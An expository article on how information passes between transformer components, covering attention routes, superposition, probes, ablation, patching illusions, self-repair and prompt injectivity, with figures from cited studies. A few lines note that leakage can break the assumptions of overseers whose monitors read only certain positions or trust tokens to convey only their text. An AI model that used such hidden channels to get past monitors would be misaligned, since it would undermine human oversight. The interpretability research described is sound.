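# Information leakage between supposedly separate components in neural networks

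## The parts of a transformer and what counts as leakage

Information leakage in a neural network occurs when a component receives information about something that its designer meant to have no effect on it. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many rounds of simple arithmetic, using numerical weights learned from data. The people who build, study and supervise these programs divide them into parts, and much of their work depends on the parts staying separate. An engineer who runs a language model for thousands of customers assumes that one customer's text has no effect on another's answer. A researcher may read the vector at a word's position as a description of that word. Only some of these assumptions hold, and identifying which ones requires knowing how the parts connect.

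### From a sentence to a prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which extend a text one token at a time from left to right. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser might split the prompt "The Colosseum is in" into four tokens, "The", "Colosseum", "is" and "in". An embedding matrix supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the network then keeps a separate vector for each position in the sequence at every layer. Embeddings alone do not encode word order, so older models such as GPT-2 add a second vector that depends on the position. Many newer models build position into the attention step instead.

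Attention moves information between positions. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), an attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by one weight matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each available position by other matrices to get a key and a value. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key, gives a score. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights that sum to one. The head's output at position i is

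output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), summed over positions j ≤ i,

where a(i, j) is the weight and v(j) is the value vector. Say that at "in" one head assigns 0.05 to "The", 0.80 to "Colosseum", 0.05 to "is" and 0.10 to "in" itself. Then most of what the head copies to the last position comes from "Colosseum".

The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. It gives later positions a weight of exactly zero, so no information from "in" can reach the vector at "Colosseum".

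Each layer runs many heads in parallel and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original width. Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector they read, and this running sum is the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream is 768 numbers wide. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) writes the vector at any layer as an exact sum of the token embedding, the position embedding and every earlier component's contribution. These contributions all share the same 768 dimensions, and a network can represent more than 768 features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

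After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has learned that the Colosseum is in Rome, "Rome" scores high. By then, the vector at "in" must contain some information about the Colosseum, and transformers are designed to move information between positions in this way.

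Recent models depart from this textbook design, mostly in how information passes between layers. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3, a 93-layer model with a width of 7,168, uses learned queries to weight up to nine sources at a time: the input embedding, summaries of completed blocks of layers, and the running sum within the current block. Raschka describes two other departures in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. DeepSeek V4 keeps four parallel residual streams and repeatedly mixes them. In Google's small Gemma 4 E2B, only the first 15 of 35 layers compute their own keys and values, and the other 20 reuse those of earlier layers.

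*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets a model grow without a matching increase in computation per token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for any one token (DeepSeek, 2026). When a model is served, the operator's software groups many users' requests into a batch and processes them in one pass, because the hardware runs faster that way. Tokens in one request don't attend to tokens in another, but the requests share the hardware and the low-level routines. DeepSeek wrote "batch-invariant" versions of those routines, which return identical numbers for a request whatever else is in the batch.

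### Where people draw the boundaries

Four kinds of people rely on the separation between components. The architect designs the network. The interpreter tries to work out how the trained network produces its answers. The operator runs the network for users, and the overseer judges whether its behaviour is acceptable. One person may have several of these roles.

| Boundary | Who relies on it | The working assumption |
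| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Overseer | A generated token conveys what its text says and no more |
| Position | Interpreter | The vector at a position describes the token there |
| Head | Interpreter | One can describe a head's job without the other heads |
| Layer | Architect, interpreter | Each layer is a distinct stage of processing |
| Concept unit | Overseer | A unit with the label "wing colour" reports wing colour alone |
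| Parameter block | Architect | Knowledge trained into a block stays there, so deleting the block removes it |
| Request in a batch | Operator | One user's text cannot affect another user's answer |
| Model | Overseer | A model acquires no traits from another model except through visible content |

These boundaries differ greatly in how strongly they are enforced. The causal mask is arithmetic, so training cannot get around it. The separation between requests depends on how carefully engineers wrote the serving software. Very little enforces the boundary between positions, because the vector at a position starts as that token's embedding and every attention layer then adds information from other tokens.

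### Leakage and intended mixing

Attention exists to move information, so if every transfer between components counted as a leak, the whole architecture would be at fault. Computer security faced the same problem long ago. The nearest precedent is the *covert channel*, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as an unintended or unauthorised channel that lets two cooperating entities transfer information in a way that violates the system's security policy but doesn't exceed their access rights. Every step in such a transfer may be permitted, but the channel is covert because the transfer breaks a written policy.

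The definition of leakage in a neural network keeps that reference to a stated intention but drops the cooperating entities, because training can produce a leak that nobody planned. The copy of "Colosseum" that reaches "in" is intended mixing. If information about the Colosseum changed the answer to another user's request in the same batch, even slightly, that would be leakage.

Security researchers use a strict test called noninterference for boundaries that should be absolute. They hold the permitted inputs fixed, vary the secret ones, and check that the public output stays identical. This test suits requests in a batch, but not a component that may properly carry some of the information being tested for. For example, a bird's wing colour is a clue to its species, so a unit that reports wing colour perfectly will also carry some information about species. *In Defense of Information Leakage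 in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore measures leakage against a baseline: leakage about the task occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the unit Ĉ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does. The paper argues that some leakage is benign, and even necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, so the term does not imply a fault.

One awkward result of defining leakage by intention is that the same transfer of information can count as leakage in one setting and not in another. Nothing in a transformer's design requires the vector at a position to describe only its own token, so an interpreter who assumes this has misdescribed the network, and the network has not leaked anything. But if an overseer builds a monitor that reads only some positions and relies on certain information staying out of them, the same transfer violates that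 design. The practical damage may be much the same in both cases, which is a reason to study the transfers first and decide afterwards whether to call them leakage.

### Presence: probes

"The component contains information about X" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that someone could read X from the component (presence), that the network uses that information (use), or that the component can hold a certain number of bits (capacity).

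Researchers usually test whether a network's internal vectors contain a piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier, on those vectors. To test whether the vector at "in" contains the country, a researcher would collect that vector from many prompts about landmarks, label each with the right country, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the held-out prompts indicates that the vector contains the country.

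High probe accuracy may also indicate that the probe is good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang checked for this with control tasks, in which they gave each word type a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Accuracy can be similar on the real task and the control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a result from Voita and Titov in which probes at one layer scored 97.5 percent on the real task and 91.9 percent on the control. Voita and Titov also measured the length of the code needed to transmit the labels given the vectors, which takes into account the effort the probe requires. The real task needed 85 kilobits and the control needed 470.

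### Use: ablation and patching

Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the network does anything with what the probe reads. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove the point with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and outputs their sum. It has three internal units:

- unit A computes i + j
- unit B computes i + j + k
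- unit C computes k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals unit B. For inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The output doesn't depend on unit A, although a probe on A recovers i + j without error on every input. From the probe, an interpreter might well conclude that the network adds i and j, stores the result in A, and then adds k from C. We can test this by copying the value of A from a run on 4, 5 and 6, which is 9, into A during the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the network added A and C, the output would become 9 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6 because the weight on A is zero.

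In trained networks, too, a probe can find a property that the task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes extracted such properties with high accuracy. Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found and measured the change in behaviour. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which seems right.

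To test whether a network uses the information in a component, researchers interfere with the network. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero, or to its average, and see how the network's behavior changes. This may destroy several kinds of information at once, because the vector at "in" reflects which landmark the text names, that the text is English, and that it states a fact about a location. Activation patching changes only what differs between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one chosen vector with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that vector carries the identity of the landmark and the network uses it. The swap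 in the small adder was also an activation patch.

Copying a Louvre vector into the Colosseum run tests whether the original vector was necessary for "Rome", while copying a Colosseum vector into the Louvre run tests whether that vector is sufficient. When applied to one component at a time, the necessity test misses a component if another can produce "Rome" without it, and the sufficiency test misses a component that can produce "Rome" only together with another.

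So a null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Some networks have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which the backup restored about 70 percent of the lost effect, which made the original head look less important than it was. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes another cause of misleading null results. A vector may hold two copies of a fact, with the probe using one and the network using the other. An intervention guided by the probe then changes the copy that the network doesn't use, so the output stays the same and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use the fact.

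### Capacity: mutual information

Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one quantity tells you about another. For a vector R and a property N, *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) writes it as

I(R; N) = H(N) − H(N | R),

where H(N) is the uncertainty about N beforehand and H(N | R) is what remains once R is known. If N is equally likely to be singular or plural, H(N) is one bit. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, shows that R carries at least 0.53 bits about N. It is only a lower bound, since a better probe might extract more. The true figure can also be high when no practical probe finds anything: *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the plans it describes and is useless to a reader who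 cannot decrypt it.

Capacity is the most mutual information that a channel could carry under any choice of inputs. The number of bits in a vector sets an upper limit. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds at most 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, as Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. To measure how much a model could recover, they froze its weights and used gradient descent to find, for each text, a single input vector that would make the model reproduce that text. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they reached 1,568 tokens of book text at 99 percent accuracy, but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector supplied nearly the same amount of information in both cases, roughly 4,900 and 4,500 bits, because the model can predict much of an ordinary book without it. Both figures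 are under a tenth of the 65,536 bits that a vector of that model's width could store.

These vectors came from a deliberate search, and the result does not imply that a model packs its own vectors so densely or could use such a vector for anything but recitation. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tightened the procedure until the model reproduced each text perfectly. The texts averaged about 1,440 tokens on the same Llama model. They then placed such vectors in front of ordinary test questions, with the original text still in view. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, and it lost almost all ability to generate answers. They infer that the vector can work by steering the model into reciting the text, without encoding content that the model can use flexibly. When they blocked the vector's interactions in the early layers, the model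 could generate answers again.

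## Heads and neurons that write to the same residual stream

Attention heads and neurons read only the residual stream, which is the sum of the embeddings and everything that earlier components wrote. They have no dedicated connections to one another, and the sum does not separate one component's output from another's. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small receives this sum as 768 numbers, and it can isolate an earlier head's contribution only if that contribution lies along a direction that few other components use.

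### Superposition and interference

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes the usual picture, in which every feature has its own direction and the vector at a position is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. A component recovers a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction. This works perfectly if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. Under superposition, some directions overlap, which causes errors in what a component reads. These errors are called interference.

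The smallest example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5. If the features have strengths a, b and c, a component that reads the first one gets

a − 0.5b − 0.5c.

When only the second feature is active, with strength 1, the reader of the first gets −0.5 instead of 0. A neuron that sets negative inputs to zero removes this error. But if the first and second features are both active with strength 1, their readers each get 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and every reader gets 0. Superposition therefore works well only while few features are active at once.

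In 768 dimensions most pairs of directions overlap far less than this, but there are many more pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the channels through which each pair of components exchanges information may themselves be in superposition, with no clear geometric separation between them. Anyone who describes one head without the others is assuming that the relevant angles are close to 90 degrees.

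### A map of possible channels

The weights fix these angles once training ends, so a researcher can compute them without running the model. Wang does so with a coupling coefficient,

C = ||RW|| / (||R|| ||W||),

where W is the matrix through which the writer adds to the stream, R is the matrix through which the reader takes from it, and ||·|| is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. A neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, so for two neurons C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the first one's writing direction and the second one's reading direction. At 120 degrees it would be 0.5. If the writer and reader had random orientations, the average of C² would be exactly 1/d, which for d = 768 corresponds to a C of about 0.036. For two heads, C is the same as the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced in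 2021 to study small models by hand.

Wang computed C for every pair of a writer and a later reader in seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs. An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Averaged over these three routes, 70 to 89 percent of the head pairs in each model were more than two standard deviations from chance.

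Many of those pairs overlap less than chance would predict. In GPT-2 small, 65 percent of head pairs were significantly below chance on the value route, and only 25 percent were above it. During Pythia's training, strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, and below-chance overlap developed later, between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Training therefore separates some heads from one another, even though this isn't an explicit goal, but pairs with low coupling can still pass information. A significant score isn't necessarily a large one, since trained weights rarely have random orientations. When Wang compared each head pair with other pairs of the same kind, only 1,051 of 28,512 candidate channels in GPT-2 small stood out.

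These channels divide GPT-2 small's heads into five groups. One group of 30 includes all five of the model's induction heads, which let it copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To test the group, Wang fed the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again, and measured how much better it predicted the second block. Replacing the outputs of the 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7 percent of this improvement. Doing the same to random sets of heads matched by layer removed a median of 1.9 percent. Replacing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent, so about a third of the improvement depended on other heads in the group that have almost no effect individually. Testing heads one at a time would therefore have missed them.

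Wang then combined the couplings of all the heads to find two directions in the stream that many heads share. These directions represent position more than token identity. Deleting them at every layer removed 82 to 96 percent of the copying ability in six models, compared with at most 3 percent for two random directions.

But the deletion also damaged ordinary prediction. Loss on natural text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. The increase of 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about a fifth of its previous value, and the increase of 8.6 nats in the largest Pythia model cuts it to about 1/5,400. A model this damaged can hardly do anything, so the Pythia results are poor evidence that the two directions matter specifically for copying.

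The map shows only potential connections. A high C means that the reader would respond if the writer wrote along the right direction, but not that the writer ever does so on real text. Wang ran one check on natural text, using pairs of neurons with a cosine of at least 0.5. The activity of these pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, which fits with real communication but does not prove it.

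In the earlier paper *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) started instead from heads known to interact. They used the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Name-mover heads in late layers copy a name to the end of the sentence. Inhibition heads in earlier layers lower the name movers' attention to the repeated name, John, so the name movers copy "Mary".

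Merullo and colleagues found that composition scores between whole heads could not reliably distinguish these interacting pairs from random ones. They then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. One component of one inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head. Deleting a single such component usually reduced the name mover's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 percent. They could also switch the name mover's attention between the first and second names in the sentence, whatever the names were, by replacing an inhibition head's output with different points along one such direction.

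So a channel between two heads may occupy one dimension out of 768, and a score for the whole head can obscure it among 63 other components. Wang's comparison with similar pairs reduces the noise, but it could still miss a narrow channel.

### Interference in a trained model

Overlap matters only if it changes the network's output. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. They replaced the MLP's neurons with learned features that are easier to interpret, then multiplied the model's matrices together to get one "virtual weight" for each direct connection, such as the one from the input token "IN" to the output token "E". There were about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters, so training could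 not set each one independently.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which "E" should follow "IN". However, the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. If training could have set this weight directly, making it large would not have improved the model's predictions. The weight is a side effect of passing 4,096 tokens through 256 dimensions. The model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh this one.

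Turner and colleagues scored each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much the output probabilities would change without it, which they estimated as

½ · E[Var(a)],

where a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all the output tokens, the variance uses the model's own output probabilities, and the average runs over text. Its helpfulness is how much the loss would rise if they removed it. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and it was harmful. Size was a bad guide to importance here, although for a feature that responds to Chinese text the largest weights were also among the most helpful.

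Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. Most of the connections that superposition creates in this model therefore have almost no effect on the loss. The circuit is still complex, because nearly half of a random sample of weights helped on average, and keeping every helpful weight would leave tens of millions to interpret. The model has only one layer and no normalisation, so the proportions may be quite different in a large network.

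### One function spread over several heads

Superposition can also affect attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) uses the term "attention superposition" for a layer in which one function is spread over several heads and one head contributes to several functions. It cites an artificial case in which five functions share two heads.

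To look for computations spread across heads in trained models, He and colleagues trained replacement attention layers with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at each token. Each small head writes along a single direction. They then checked which of the original heads each small head corresponded to. About a quarter of the small heads were spread over multiple original heads. In Pythia-160M, for instance, a small head that copies "you" from earlier in the text drew almost equally on two original heads. The estimate depends on the replacement layer, which another training run might divide up differently.

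Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, found a similar spread in the indirect object task. They trained a direction to capture whether the repeated name comes first or second, and swapped its value between sentences. If the direction carries that information, the swap should change the model's answer to the other name. The swap produced the expected answer about 48 percent of the time when they used the output of the whole attention block in layer 8 (counting from zero). The rate was under 20 percent when they used the two most important heads in that layer together, and zero when they used any single head.

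This seems to contradict Merullo and colleagues, who could redirect a name mover through one component of one head in the same layer. The results may differ because Merullo and colleagues scaled the signal freely and measured attention, whereas Wu and colleagues used only naturally occurring values and required the final answer to change. A head can have a usable channel but, in normal operation, supply too little of the signal to determine the outcome alone.

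### Contributions that later heads erase

Researchers often judge a component by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. This method, direct logit attribution, relies on the output remaining in the residual stream until the last layer.

In one four-layer transformer, a head in the first layer writes a vector that remains in the stream through the second layer, but six heads in the third layer then often write almost exactly its opposite. Across 300 passages of text, the six heads' combined output typically cancelled about 90 percent of the original vector. When researchers subtracted the first head's output from the values that the third-layer heads read, most of the cancellation stopped, so those heads were responding to its output.

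Later heads remove most of what the first-layer head writes, perhaps partly to free space in a crowded stream. Direct attribution still credits the first-layer head with helping the model prefer "State" over "University" after "I went to university at Michigan". The head gets the same credit when researchers feed it unrelated text, so it can't be contributing anything specific to Michigan.

Turner and colleagues found that position affects a feature in their one-layer model through two paths that nearly cancel. The feature responds to line breaks in code, and its largest positive direct weights are from positions in the sequence. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost the opposite effect, so the two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount. Someone reading only the direct weights might conclude that the feature tracks position.

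### Compensation after an ablation

The backup heads that make some ablations misleading are an example of self-repair, in which other components compensate for part of the ablation's effect. Researchers disagree about what causes self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute part of self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the whole stream, so removing one component changes the effect of all the others. They ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could compensate, and still found self-repair. Setting the head to zero could even increase the model's preference for the correct token, although the head had been helping. But normalisation is probably not the main cause of the backup seen in the indirect object task. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, held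 the normalisation scale in GPT-2 small at its original values while they ablated the name movers, and the backup heads' contribution still grew 81 percent as much as it did when the scale could change.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) describes two other mechanisms in the same task. Backup heads copy names, and they attend more to the correct name when the name movers are ablated. Negative heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. When the name movers are ablated, negative heads attend less to that name and so suppress it less. In both cases the later heads receive the name movers' output as input, so the ablation changes their behaviour.

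Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this compensation is an opposition that was already there. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that account for just over half of the verdict. They then varied the core's signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = 0 they are midway between their values for the true and false versions of the statement, and at λ = −1 they have the values for the opposite version. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the correct verdict is close to a straight line:

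E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −3. In a normal run the component contributes −2, which pushes against the correct verdict. If a researcher removes the core's signal, setting λ to 0, the contribution becomes +1. The component's response to the core has not changed, even though it appears to have switched on to repair the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the effects they checked.

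They also show that common ablations do not necessarily remove a signal. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, with a neutral value of 2. Setting the neuron to zero moves it past the value for "false" to λ = −2, which is a strong signal in the wrong direction. Later components then respond to that signal as well as to the loss of the original.

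The magnitude of a component's slope γ tended to be larger when its reading direction aligned more closely with the core's writing direction, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across all the models. This is some evidence that weights can be used to predict which channels carry information, although the alignment did not predict whether a component would oppose or reinforce the core.

Ahmad and colleagues make a good case that no separate repair process is needed for this task. Backup heads could fit the same equation if their own contribution and the opposing term roughly cancel in a normal run. But the main evidence comes from a single true-or-false question, and the researchers selected components that write words related to truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, they could test ten heads from the indirect object task, and seven followed the line. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is much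 noisier on general text.

### Patching a direction the network does not normally use

A feature rarely fills a whole component, so researchers often patch a single direction. They replace the part of a vector that lies along that direction with its value from another input and leave the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can produce an illusion. They illustrate the problem with a small network that outputs its own input x. It has three hidden units:

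- the first holds x, but its output weight is 0
- the second always holds 0, and its output weight is 2
- the third holds x, and its output weight is 1

For an input of 1, the units hold 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. If we take the direction that combines the first two units equally and patch in its value from a run on 5, the units become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is 0 on every real input. It doesn't change the third unit, the only one that the network normally uses, even though the output makes the patch appear to have found where the network stores x.

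Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small. They studied an MLP between the inhibition heads and the name movers that has little role in the indirect object task, and found a direction in it that shifted the answer towards the wrong name when patched. When they patched only the part of this direction that can affect the MLP's output, most of the effect disappeared. They also found such a direction in an MLP with random weights, which suggests that its existence depends more on the MLP's position than on what the MLP learned.

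Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" on the grounds that it describes facts about the geometry of representations. They also argue that the test would label even the correct direction an illusion. In the toy network, the correct direction is the third unit alone, but part of that direction also has no effect on the output. Removing that part and patching only the remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

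That counterexample depends on a choice of scale. The remaining direction has a length of about 0.45, and rescaling it to length 1, as is usual for patching, brings the output to 5. But the spurious direction then passes the rescaled test too, because this network has only one output and so only one direction that can affect it. The toy network therefore can't be used to determine whether the test is sound.

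Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. Patching the MLP directions changed the model's answer as intended at most 4.2 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for a direction in the residual stream. In one case the patch reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent on average but changed only 4.2 percent of the answers.

Makelov and colleagues concede that such directions are in some sense a "necessity of linear algebra". Both sides accept that a patch can work through a path that is inactive on normal inputs. A successful patch along a learned direction therefore shows that a component could use a piece of information to affect the output, but further evidence is needed to show that it normally does.

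### Keeping the streams apart

If one shared stream causes these problems, a designer could try using several. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, keep the token embeddings in a stream that no layer can change and let attention and the MLPs write to a second stream. The model adds the two streams to make its final prediction. Kerce and Fox trained four small models, with increasing degrees of separation, on simple children's stories.

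| Model | What the design keeps separate | Parameters | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Nothing | 22.2 million | 1.81 |
| Frozen token stream | Token embeddings | 21.2 million | 1.84 |
| Late fusion | Token embeddings and attention heads | 18.5 million | 1.91 |
| Fully separated | Token embeddings, heads and MLP channels | 13.4 million | 2.10 |

The late-fusion model's perplexity is about 10 percent higher than the standard model's, and the fully separated model's is about 34 percent higher. Some of this gap may come from the smaller number of parameters. But the late-fusion model was easier to modify. Suppressing the heads most sensitive to word position had much less effect on how well it chose a sensible referent for a pronoun (a drop of 0.16 standard deviations, against 0.67 in the standard model). The separation works in only one direction, because context cannot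 enter the token stream but the MLPs read both streams and write their output to the second.

*Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) tests whether separate streams prevent a model from compensating for ablated heads. Two models had the same pair of streams, but one also received a training signal at every layer, which pushed each layer to improve the prediction on its own. Ablating heads had effects 5 to 23 times larger in that model than in the other, which compensated for most of the damage even though its streams were separate.

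The figure of 23 is poorly supported. It is the ratio of an average change of 1.15 percentage points to one of 0.05 over 50 test cases, and individual results in the first model varied so much (a standard deviation of 6.32) that its average could easily be due to chance. The effect on capitalisation was larger, an 11.4-point drop against 2.1, but that test had only eight cases.

A less drastic option is to weaken the stream. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, point out that the current token's embedding stays in the sum while the model predicts the next token, and may interfere with that prediction. They trained 150-million-parameter models that could learn where to reduce what one layer passes to the next. Scores on four text benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Removing the residual path completely made training worse, because the learning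 signal then had to pass through the layers, where it is less stable.

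## Token positions that hold the content of other tokens

When researchers call a vector "the vector for *in*", they are identifying it by the token its residual stream started from. But after a few layers, much of its content may come from other tokens.

### Mixtures of mixtures

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in" again and follow one head in each of the first two layers. Suppose that in the first layer the head at "is" puts 0.7 of its attention weight on "Colosseum". The vector at "is" now contains its own embedding plus some information about the Colosseum. Suppose that in the second layer the head at "in" puts 0.6 of its weight on "is" and none on "Colosseum". It still receives information about the Colosseum, because it copies from a vector that already has some. In general, the weight that leads from position i back to position j through two layers of attention is

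Σ a₂(i, k) · a₁(k, j), summed over the positions k from j to i.

The route through "is" contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, although the second layer's attention map shows no link between "in" and "Colosseum". The value matrices determine which parts of a vector a head copies, so 0.42 is a share of attention, not an amount of information.

The number of possible routes between two tokens grows with depth. Information can also stay at the same position for a layer, since the residual stream carries it forward. A 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small has 352,716 possible routes between two tokens ten positions apart, even if each layer has only one head.

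In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) traced this process in a network small enough to follow. Their method starts from a vector and looks for other inputs that produce nearly the same vector. The vector encodes whatever those inputs have in common. A second network proposes the inputs, and the researchers run each one through the original network to check how close its vector is.

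A model with two layers and one attention head per layer was trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. It answered 99.5 percent of test prompts correctly. In the first layer, the "v" after the bar attends to the earlier copies of "v", and its vector then contains the count. In the second layer, the colon attends to that "v" and copies the count. For a prompt with three copies of "g", the inputs that produced nearly the same vector at the colon also had a count of three, but the letter could be "c" or "m" instead. The vector at the colon therefore contains the count, which appears nowhere in the prompt, and very little information about the letter. Activation patching confirmed that the answer depends on this route.

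### Information from tokens that receive almost no attention

Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer model to add three-digit numbers. The first digit of the answer depends on the hundreds digits and on whether the tens digits produce a carry. One attention head at the equals sign supplies this carry information.

On one prompt, this head put almost all its attention weight on the second number's tens digit, an 8. Its output also contained information about the first number's tens digit, though an interpreter would conclude otherwise from the attention map. In all the inputs that gave nearly the same output, the first number's tens digit was between 4 and 8, which guarantees a carry. When the researchers tried digits outside that range, the attention pattern changed and the output was very different.

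This happens because softmax weights sum to one, so each weight depends on the scores of all the tokens. Suppose the 8 has a score of 3, and the other digit has a score of 0 if it is between 4 and 8 and a score of 6 otherwise. The 8 gets 95 percent of the weight in the first case and 5 percent in the second. An output that consists almost entirely of the value vector for 8 is therefore evidence that the other digit is between 4 and 8, even though the head copied almost nothing from that digit.

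The causal mask avoids this problem because it excludes later positions whatever they contain, whereas a learned weight near zero depends on the content of the token that receives it. This tiny model uses vectors of 32 numbers, but every softmax head works the same way. A blank entry in an attention map therefore never proves that a token had no influence.

### Different prompts, different vectors

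The counting model seems to discard the letter once it has the count, but Huang and colleagues note that a trace of the letter remains. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that some trace of the prompt almost always remains.

Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth components. The parameters start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution, and training takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

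s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ),

where θ stands for the trained parameters and r(s; θ) is the final vector at the last position of prompt s. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective. The proof has three steps.

1. **Collisions are rare among possible parameters.** The components are real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal a power series. Combining such functions gives another one, so the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts is a real-analytic function of θ. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial has only finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. One setting of θ that separates the two prompts rules out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in the last token, that token's embedding can separate them. If they first differ earlier, a head that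 attends almost entirely to that position can.
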